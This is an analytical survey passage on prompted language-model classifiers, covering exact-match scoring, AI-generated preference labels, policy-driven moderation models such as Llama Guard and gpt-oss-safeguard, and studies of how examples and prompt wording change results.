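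### How exact matching counts a near miss

Most extraction tests give credit only if an answer's boundaries and type match exactly. Suppose the right answers for the Turing sentence are "Turing" and "Princeton", and a model returns "Turing" and "from Princeton". Half its answers are right and it has found half the entities, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. If it had returned only "Turing", precision would be 1, recall would still be 0.50, and F1 would be 0.67. The near miss scores worse than leaving Princeton out because it counts as a false answer as well as a missed one.

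This rule penalizes prompted models most, because a prompted model may find the right item without knowing whether the dataset includes titles, articles or full dates. A fine-tuned model learns these conventions from its training examples. When Levy and colleagues examined 50 errors on familiar relations, 42% were inexact spans, such as "8 February 1985" where the dataset had "1985". Another 36% were faults in the dataset, mostly missing facts. GoLLIE likewise lost points for labelling years as times, as the guidelines required, because the dataset's annotators hadn't.

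Fine-tuned models also score lower under exact matching. The Japanese models that beat BERT scored 88.2 to 91.4 under relaxed matching and 84.0 to 88.0 under exact matching. For CASIE, where event spans were annotated inconsistently, GoLLIE's developers ignored event boundaries and accepted partial matches for participants. That was reasonable for judging whether the model had identified the events, but it would be too lenient for a program that removes patients' names from medical records, because leaving half a name in the record is a failure.

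## 2022 to 2026: Written rules as classifiers for moderation and model training

A prompted classifier can also help people oversee other AI systems. A person writes a rule in ordinary language, and a model applies it to users' messages or to another model's replies. Some developers train models on the resulting verdicts, and others use them to block or flag text in a product. In either case, a developer who rewrites the rule needs the verdicts to change accordingly. Webson and Pavlick's results with misleading instructions suggest that they may not.

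### Preference labels from a written principle

Hired labellers ranked alternative answers by hand for InstructGPT. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave part of this work to a model to train an assistant at Anthropic to be helpful and harmless. They kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, but a model labelled all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness.

Each labelling prompt contains a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. Under one principle, the model picks the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A few solved comparisons come first, and the prompt ends with "The answer is:". The labelling model was usually a base model, so this is few-shot prompting with rank classification.

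Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. Reply (A) recommends an app, and reply (B) explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. To use invented numbers, the model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.1 and "(B)" 0.4. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.2 and 0.8, and these become the training label. A second model, the preference model, learns to give each reply a score *r*. With *q* for the label of (B), here 0.8, and *σ* for the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, its loss is

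$$L=-q\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)-(1-q)\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The loss is lowest when (B) scores 1.39 points higher than (A), because *σ*(1.39) is 0.8. With a hard label of 1 for (B), a larger gap would always lower the loss, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. Reinforcement learning then follows, as it did for InstructGPT.

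They also had the labelling model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning usually stated which reply was better, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. For example, 0.98 became 0.6, which kept the model's choice but removed most of its confidence.

Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because these workers were told to prefer replies that explained an objection over evasive ones. The workers who produced the older labels had no such instruction and often preferred evasive replies. With too much training, the new assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

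### How often the labels match people's

Bai and colleagues first tested models on 221 pairs of replies that Anthropic researchers had ranked. The models picked the better reply well over 90% of the time. The researchers then added 217 harder pairs. On the full set, accuracy rose with model size, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion weights would match a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

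Agreement was lower on ordinary human preference data. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used Google's PaLM 2 to label pairs of summaries and chatbot replies. With the best prompt for each task, the largest version agreed with the human choice on 78.0% of summary comparisons, 69.1% of helpfulness comparisons and 72.1% of harmlessness comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Human raters agree with each other on 73% to 77% of the summary comparisons. The model's 78.0% doesn't show that it was as reliable as a person, because that figure covers only pairs on which the human rater was very confident.

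More guidance in the prompt didn't always help. Detailed instructions like those given to human raters raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.4% but changed it by less than one percentage point on the other two tasks. Adding eight demonstrations to these instructions lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8%.

Even so, human raters liked assistants trained on PaLM 2's labels about as much as those trained on human labels, for both summaries and helpfulness. They judged 88% of replies harmless after training on the model's labels, compared with 76% after training on human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated that the model's labels cost less than a tenth as much. However, *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that a model's preferences agreed closely with people's on some kinds of prompt but had notable deficiencies on others.

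### Order and length

The order of the summaries can also bias these comparisons, much as GPT-3 was biased towards labels near the end of the prompt. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 compare each pair of summaries twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted how often it chose the same position both times. The largest version did so for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In these cases the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second.

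To correct for this, they averaged the two runs. If a summary gets a probability of 0.9 when listed first and 0.4 when listed second, its final label is 0.65. Averaging doubles the computation, and it can't produce a useful label if the model's output depends only on position, because every pair would then get 0.5.

Length can also affect judgements. Lee and colleagues measured this in people, who preferred summaries from the model trained on PaLM 2's labels to those from the model without that training 71% of the time. The preferred summaries were also longer, averaging 164 characters against 132. The researchers fitted a curve of win rate against the ratio of the two lengths and estimated a win rate of 59% at equal lengths. This may overcorrect, since a longer summary can be better because it covers more. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) mentions a similar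 correction for model judges that favour wordy answers.

### Llama Guard's replaceable list of rules

Older moderation classifiers each enforce a fixed policy, so a company with different rules has to train another. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) puts the policy in the prompt instead. The prompt contains a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, gives the numbers of the categories. In one of the paper's examples, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the assistant's suggestion to steal one from a zoo falls under criminal planning.

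Meta's researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on about three-quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and replies, which in-house experts had labelled under six categories. They removed some categories from each training prompt so that the model would depend on the list it was given. If they removed every category that a text violated, they changed its label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise them.

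They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. A perfect classifier scores 1. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on users' messages from its own test set, compared with 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service, which enforces different categories. The more relevant test used OpenAI's data and categories, which Llama Guard had not trained on:

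| Classifier | Score on OpenAI's data |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with descriptions and 2 to 4 examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |

Inan and colleagues took this as evidence that the model adapts well to a new policy. But replacing the list raised the score by only 0.01, less than the examples did, so most of the 0.847 came from the two policies' shared idea of unsafe text. Llama Guard also had trouble naming the right category, because its policy doesn't separate hate from calls for violence as OpenAI's does.

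Developers could also adapt Llama Guard by training it further. With only 20% of the training data from ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, it did about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it. Inan and colleagues warned that the model might do badly in languages other than English, on matters outside its training data, and on parts of the policy that their examples didn't cover.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

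OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's policy and a text, and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier must instead infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a game forum could write its own rule about posts on cheating and revise it at any time.

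OpenAI fine-tuned the two versions, with about 20 and 120 billion weights, from its open gpt-oss models. They follow the approach of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' verdicts.

The table gives results in per cent from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the first test, the prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy. The other two columns give F1 scores on public data. The first of these uses the same OpenAI dataset on which Meta had tested Llama Guard.

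| Model | Several policies | OpenAI's 2022 data | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

A score of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on individual policies. If a prompt held five policies and a model judged each correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. The extra training raised this score by 11 to 14 points but the public scores by only 2.5 to 4.2. OpenAI didn't report whether the policies in the first test were new to the models, so the result is weak evidence of how well they apply unfamiliar rules.

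OpenAI says that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every text takes a lot of time and computation. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out texts on a sensitive subject and sends only those to Safety Reasoner. Even so, OpenAI says safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computation in some of its launches. The written reasoning can also misstate the policy, so developers can't rely on it to describe the rule accurately.

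### Changing the policy

A model can score well on a standard safety test without using the policy in its prompt, because most companies' policies overlap. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three specialised safety classifiers. Removing the policy from the prompt changed average accuracy by at most two percentage points.

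They then altered the policy. One version allowed any mention of self-harm and forbade any mention of sexual content. Another forbade even neutral questions on sensitive subjects, such as where to find resources on self-harm. For a policy change from *s* to *s′*, they measured the share of the *N* verdicts that changed:

$$\text{steerability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i\mid s')\neq f(x_i\mid s)\}$$

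More than 15% of verdicts on 779 prompts in four languages should have changed, but on average only about 5% did. The models could follow an unusual rule when it didn't conflict with their training. Most of them labelled sports-related texts perfectly under a policy that forbade only mentions of ball sports. But the Claude models and one other mislabelled 15% to 45% of texts that were harmful in the ordinary sense, which this policy allowed. Llama Guard also did poorly.

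When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mentions of safety from the prompt, more than twice as many verdicts changed. The models had evidently been able to use the altered definitions. This resembles the earlier finding that familiar label words can outweigh an instruction, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of mentioning safety elsewhere in the prompt.

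Weng and colleagues got a much larger response by switching from a strict policy to a lenient one. Their models judged records of what AI agents had done, such as running code. They also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent. Since a model can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, they subtracted that rate:

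$$\text{excess}=P(\text{change}\mid\text{equivalent rewrite})-P(\text{change}\mid\text{same prompt})$$

The table gives their results in per cent. The last column covers rewrites that only moved the exceptions to the front of the policy.

| Model | Changed, strict to lenient | Changed, same prompt | Excess, all equivalent rewrites | Excess, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
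| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5 | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0 | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0 | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 32.0 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

All but one of the 516 changes in the first column went from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected. This shows that the models were using the policy, but not that they changed the right verdicts. The results may differ from those of Alloula and colleagues because a lenient policy mostly affects borderline cases, whereas allowing all mentions of self-harm contradicts what models learn in safety training.

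Real changes in the rules had a far larger effect than meaningless rewrites in Weng and colleagues' figures, although they concluded that models respond about as strongly to both. The rewrites still matter for a company comparing two products whose scores differ by a few points. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model they tested, showed no excess. They rated it "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts came from clear cases under equivalent rewrites. But random changes would give about 30%, since three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent and about half the cases in the main sample were clear.

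### Editing one rule at a time

A narrower test deletes only the rule that a text breaks, so that the right verdict becomes "safe". In *LPG* (2026), Qwen3-4B, with reasoning enabled, changed its verdict to "safe" in 82% of such cases, while DynaGuard-8B, a specialised policy classifier, did so in 36%. The two models had nearly the same F1 with the full policy (55.1 and 56.6), so the difference was not visible in those scores.

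Llama Guard's training already included examples of this kind. *SingGuard* (2026) extends the idea by widening or narrowing rules, adding exemptions and changing which rule takes priority, then relabelling the same text under each version. This is meant to make the model follow the rules as currently written instead of a fixed idea of what is unsafe.

A test also needs cases where editing the rule should not change the verdict. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), a model's safe-or-unsafe output was right in all 30 cases where an edited rule changed the correct answer, but in only 24 of 30 where it didn't. All six errors involved a limit on how long data could be kept, which the researchers had cut from 90 days to 30. The model marked storage for 14 days as unsafe, although both limits allow it. The model's second output, a choice between "compliant" and "violation", instead wrongly passed all six cases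 that the new limit forbade.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) guards against such one-sided errors by having the model judge each image under two policies that require different verdicts, and giving credit only if both verdicts are right. A model can also be tested on naming the rules a text breaks. The 8-billion-weight version of *AdaGuard* (2026), built for policies that users write themselves, identified exactly the right set of rules in 77.1% of its developers' test examples.

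## 2024 to 2026: Whether examples and wording still change results

In 2021, small changes to a prompt could greatly change GPT-3's accuracy. Since then, developers have tuned models on thousands of tasks with instructions, and many models now write out their reasoning before answering. In Weng and colleagues' tests, rewording a moderation policy without changing its meaning changed few verdicts. Examples and wording still affect results, but some of the largest reported effects come from how researchers extract the answers from the models' output.

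### Hundreds of demonstrations

Llama 3.1 has a context window of 128,000 tokens, about 60 times as large as GPT-3's, so a prompt can now contain hundreds or thousands of solved examples. This is called many-shot prompting, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) cites *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that more examples improve performance. It also cites *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that more examples don't always help, especially with smaller models, and that too many can reduce performance.

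*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 200 questions from each of six datasets. Accuracy averaged 74.5% with no examples, 76.9% with 100, 77.8% with 200 and 76.9% with 300. On elementary mathematics, 100 examples raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.5%, but 300 raised it only to 58.5%. On BoolQ, the model did best with no examples.

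Choosing relevant examples worked at least as well as adding more. When a program searched a pool of 300 examples for the five most similar to each question, accuracy averaged 78.3%. Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best set-ups on any dataset. They didn't run the same test on the two- or three-point gain from examples over zero-shot prompting, so that gain is uncertain too.

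Examples may work less well with reasoning models. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that they hurt the performance of R1, its model trained to reason at length before answering. But Zhang and Xu (2026), in *TransMode-LLM*, found that five examples improved the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by up to 42.9% when it predicted from survey data how people had travelled, such as by car, by bus or on foot. The examples may have helped because they contained information about local travel habits, which a model can't work out by reasoning, whereas a mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it.

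### From zero to eight examples on AG News

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models on 200 AG News items with up to eight demonstrations. The instruction listed the four categories and asked for only the category name. The table gives F1 averaged over the categories, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
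| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

One example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 34 points. A single news item can't teach a model to sort news, so the model must already have had the ability. Dwivedi and Soni suggest it needed the example to learn what form the answer should take. They attribute its collapse with eight examples to a prompt too long for the model, but this seems unlikely because AG News items are short, and eight of them take up a tiny part of a 128,000-token window.

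Llama 3.3 70B had the highest zero-shot score of the five models and scored lower with any number of examples than with none. Dwivedi and Soni propose that one or two examples prompt the model to reason about them instead of naming a category, and that more examples partly restore the short format. They didn't test this explanation.

The design makes it hard to separate the number of examples from the choice of examples. Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of examples for each number and sorted it by category. With three examples or fewer, at least one of the four categories had none. Sorting was meant to control for the effect of order, but it only holds the order constant. Every prompt with the same number of examples ended with the same one, so a bias towards the last label would affect all 200 items in the same way. Llama 4 Scout's scores with one, two and three examples (69.5, 82.0 and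 70.4) look more like the effect of particular examples than of their number, as Dwivedi and Soni suggest.

Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test items but not the choice of examples. For Llama 3.3 70B, the interval is 57.4 to 69.4 with two examples and 86.4 to 94.5 with none. The fall is too large for the choice of test items to explain, but two other examples might have given a very different score. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini weren't statistically significant, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming gains of that size would take at least 700 items.

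### When a program misreads the answer

Llama 3.3 70B often replied with a sentence instead of a category name. Dwivedi and Soni used a parser, a program that extracts the category from each reply. Their first version found no category in 19.5% of replies when the prompt had no examples and in 76% when it had five, and those replies counted as wrong. With five examples, the model scored 25.6 with this parser and 78.5 with a corrected one. This 53-point difference is about twice the model's largest real loss from adding examples.

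The published explanation of the fault doesn't fit the published code. Dwivedi and Soni give a sample reply that ends by classifying the item as "World", and say the first parser couldn't find that word. But the printed version of that parser searches the whole reply for each category name, so it would have found it. The printed correction could only help with replies that contain "Science/Technology" in some other form, and these could hardly make up three-quarters of the total. The sample reply also exceeds the models' 20-token limit.

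The corrected parser can also make mistakes, because it takes the first category name in the reply. If a reply called an item "a story about world markets" before choosing Business, the parser would record World. Some of the 70B model's apparent decline may therefore still come from misread answers. Dwivedi and Soni recommend that researchers report the share of unreadable replies and check a sample of the raw text.

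### Up to 15 examples for natural language inference

Dikaios and colleagues avoided parsing by using rank classification. They tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights on three datasets: MNLI; QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question; and SciTail, which is based on school science questions. They repeated each test with ten random sets of demonstrations, which is a better design than using a single fixed set. The table compares each model's zero-shot F1 with its best result, with the number of examples used for the best result in brackets.

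| Model | MNLI, zero-shot | MNLI, best | SciTail, zero-shot | SciTail, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.5 | 45.4 (1) | 32.2 | 56.6 (15) |
| Phi-4-mini | 50.8 | 80.6 (15) | 41.2 | 74.5 (5) |
| Mistral 7B | 68.7 | 71.8 (10) | 72.5 | 72.8 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 68.6 (1) | 78.2 | 86.5 (1) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.9 | 80.9 (15) | 83.8 | 86.2 (10) |

Dikaios and colleagues conclude that a few examples are generally enough. Their results only partly support this, since 10 or 15 examples gave the best score in 7 of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. They note that very few examples sometimes came a close second. Phi-4-mini clearly needed more examples. Its predictions on MNLI collapsed with up to five, but with 15 it did about as well as Gemma 2, which has more than twice as many weights.

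The table somewhat overstates the benefit of demonstrations, because each "best" figure is the highest score from eight set-ups on the test data. Perez and colleagues objected to this kind of selection. The selection matters little for Phi-4-mini's 30-point gain on MNLI but could explain much of Gemma 2's one-point gain.

With a single example, its label also made a difference. Dikaios and colleagues measured how far the model's labels were from the true proportions with the total variation distance. If *f*(*l*) is the share of items to which the model gives label *l*, and *t*(*l*) is the true share, the distance is

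$$\text{TVD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_l |f(l)-t(l)|$$

MNLI's three labels are equally common, so a model that gives every pair the same label has a distance of 0.67. One "neutral" example raised Llama 3.2's distance from 0.26 with no examples to 0.61, so it must have given nearly every pair the same label. One "entailment" example lowered Llama 3.1's distance from 0.14 to 0.01, but its F1 was only 68.6, because a model can use the labels in the right proportions and still assign them to the wrong pairs.

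The scoring method may have lowered some zero-shot results on QNLI. Dikaios and colleagues added up the log-probabilities of a label's tokens without adjusting for length, which gives "entailment" an advantage over "not entailment". Their prompt also asked for exactly one word, although "not entailment" is two.

### Rewording the prompt

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues found that small formatting changes, such as different capitals, spaces or separators, could significantly affect a model's performance. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues examined how much of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored.

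Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and three commercial ones: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each of six benchmarks had 12 templates. For multiple-choice questions, the templates differed in the instruction, in whether letters or numbers marked the options, and in the requested form of reply. The researchers scored the open models' answers to these questions in two ways. One was rank classification, the conventional method. In the other, the model wrote a reply, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it matched the correct answer.

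On ARC-Challenge science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under rank classification ranged from 25% (chance) to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged the written replies instead, accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Gemma 2 could evidently answer the questions with any of the templates, but some templates made the scored probabilities useless.

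Conventional scoring also made comparisons between models unreliable. Changing the options from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of the four open models on ARC-Challenge. For each pair of templates, Hua and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which for *K* models is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{k} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where *d<sub>k</sub>* is the difference between model *k*'s ranks under the two templates. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates, using the same four models for both methods within each row.

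| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. However, their multiple-choice tests changed two things at once: the model wrote a reply instead of having its options ranked, and a second model judged that reply. Earlier work had found that written answers depend less on format than first-token probabilities do, so the judge may not be necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rank correlation was 0.96 whether answers were scored by a judge or by a careful parser that recognised equivalent expressions.

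Newer training doesn't seem to explain the stability. Llama 2, a 2023 model, had a standard deviation of 14.1 points under conventional scoring and 1.8 points with a judge.

An average can stay stable while individual answers change, because gains and losses mostly cancel out over many questions. Three students checked replies from Gemma 2 or GPT-4.1-mini to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The replies were either all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions, while at least one template changed whether the reply was correct for the rest. On GPQA Diamond, the share that were all correct or all incorrect was only 52%. The choice of template can therefore matter to someone who needs a single answer, although Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact.

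Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded the question itself, whereas Hua and colleagues changed the text around it. Two 7-billion-weight models, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each answered about 600 ARC questions in the original wording and in a paraphrase by the other model. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases, possibly because the models had memorised questions from their training data. But Navarro Carranza found paraphrases that added or left out information, so some of the lower scores may reflect faulty questions.

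### Typos, stray spaces and quotation marks

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested more kinds of change, on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models. (Newer models have since replaced both commercial ones.) They used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA, and sorted the changes into four groups:

- Noise consists of typos, missing function words, and extra or missing spaces.
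- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
- Added context is a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrase is a rewording of the question by GPT-4o.

The table gives the drop in average accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change in each group. The prompts had no demonstrations.

| Model | Noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
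|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Good paraphrases barely lowered scores for any of these models except GPT-5. This agrees with the stable averages Hua and colleagues found, and suggests that Navarro Carranza's larger drops came partly from weaker paraphrases. Human raters gave about 98% of GPT-4o's paraphrases one of the top two marks on a five-point scale.

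Noise lowered every model's score, and larger models weren't much more robust. But the noise was heavier than in most people's writing. The typo program was set to alter each word with a probability of one half, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Claude's largest loss, 6.5 points, came from runs of up to ten spaces inserted after roughly one character in ten. GPT-5 and human annotators judged nearly all of the noisy questions still answerable, so the losses are real failures, but they are larger than an occasional typo would cause.

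GPT-5 lost 3.7 points when Romanou and colleagues put spaces around punctuation, while no other model in the main comparison lost more than 1.1. It also lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points from most of the other changes, including a persona, merged words and every kind of paraphrase, but less than one point from padding. These changes are very different but most of the losses are similar, so something else may have differed between the runs. Resampling the six benchmarks also gave a wide interval for GPT-5's loss from paraphrase, from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

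Answer parsing could also have contributed. The models had to put their final choice inside a fixed tag, and the program read only that tag. In a follow-up on Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out questions where the program couldn't extract an answer. Three kinds of noise then lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with an average of 5.1 points for the same kinds in the main results. Unreadable answers may explain part of the difference, but the follow-up also appears to pool all the questions, which gives the largest benchmarks more weight.

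The follow-up mainly tested whether reasoning protects a model from noise. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude's answers more accurate in general but hardly less sensitive to noise, which lowered its score by 2.4 points instead of 2.8.

Noise caused a more obvious failure in programming tasks. On HumanEval, where the model completes a short program, noise lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model's logic was often right, but it copied broken words from the prompt into its code, such as "numbe r" for "number", so the code wouldn't run.

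### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

Some questions are simply too hard for a model, however they are worded. To separate this from sensitivity to wording, Romanou and colleagues gave each answer a value of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and split the variance of these values in two. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of versions of question *i* that the model gets right, the split is

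$$\text{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\text{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\text{mean}_i\,[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}_{\text{wording}}$$

In an invented example, a model answers three questions, each worded in ten ways. It gets all ten versions of the first question right, none of the second and five of the third, so *p*, the share of versions answered correctly, is 1, 0 and 0.5. The variance of *p* is 0.167, and the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.083. Wording therefore accounts for 0.083 of the total variance of 0.25, or one third.

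Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score. It was roughly one half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The score counts every answer that changes between right and wrong, even when the changes cancel out in the average, so a score of one half doesn't mean that rewording halves a model's accuracy. The score also depends on how the prompts are altered, since heavier noise would raise it.

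Romanou and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the score. They ran each version of a question only once, so random variation counts as sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model ignores the wording but guesses the answer to the last of the three questions, with an even chance of being right. It would again get about five of the ten versions right, and the formula would attribute all of that variation to the prompt. Running every version several times would reveal the guessing, because the model would get each version right about half the time. The published scores are therefore upper limits on sensitivity to wording. Weng and colleagues' moderation tests included a correction for this random variation.

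Hua and colleagues and Romanou and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a competent rewording usually changes average accuracy on multiple-choice questions little, and both have evidence that individual answers change more often. Hua and colleagues didn't test typos or padding, which caused most of the damage Romanou and colleagues found. Their main remaining disagreement is over rankings. In *Brittlebench*, a single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, even though all six wrote their answers as text. But a few questions can reorder models with nearly equal scores, so this figure partly reflects how close the models were.

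### Other ways to classify without examples

A person who wants to classify text without labelled examples doesn't have to write an instruction for a general model. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared 38 models on 22 English datasets covering topics, sentiment, emotions and intent, such as what a bank customer wants. Besides untuned encoders such as BERT, which did poorly, the benchmark covers four kinds of model:

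- Entailment models follow Yin and colleagues' method of turning labels into hypotheses.
- Embedding models turn the text and each label description into vectors and choose the label whose vector points in the most similar direction.
- Rerankers were built to sort search results by relevance. Here the text serves as the search query and the label descriptions as the documents.
- Instruction-tuned models receive the text with a list of labels, and the option with the highest next-token probability is the answer.

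The table gives F1 from 0 to 100 for the best model of each kind, averaged over datasets.

| Model | Kind | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Reranker | 66 | 92 | 70 | 49 | 72 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | Instruction-tuned | 69 | 84 | 46 | 36 | 67 |
| GTE-large | Embedding | 54 | 85 | 59 | 37 | 62 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Entailment | 50 | 90 | 45 | 42 | 60 |

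The best reranker, Qwen3-Reranker, scored five points higher overall than the best instruction-tuned model, with most of its advantage on intent and emotion. It is also a prompted language model, but one trained to judge whether a document is relevant to a query, so its lead is evidence for specialised training rather than against prompting.

The low intent scores may partly reflect the format, because a reranker scores one label at a time, while an instruction-tuned model must choose from the whole list. Two of the three intent datasets have 59 and 77 labels, and GPT-3 had similar trouble with 77 kinds of bank request in the RAFT test. Ranking options by next-token probability may also understate what these models can do, as it did for Gemma 2 in Hua and colleagues' test. Phi-4-mini scored only 43 in Aarab's benchmark, about the same as Llama 3.2 3B, while the similarly sized Qwen3-4B scored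 65. In Dikaios and colleagues' experiments, Phi-4-mini also started poorly but improved a lot with 15 examples.

Aarab concludes that entailment models have reached a plateau. They have improved since early versions such as BART-large trained on MNLI, long a standard choice, which scored 51. Training on several NLI datasets added about six points on average, and using large instead of base versions added 3.5. But entailment models typically have around 0.3 billion weights, and Aarab didn't test any with several billion. The Qwen3-Reranker with 0.6 billion weights scored 61, only one point more than the best entailment model, so much of the best reranker's 12-point lead over that model may come from size.

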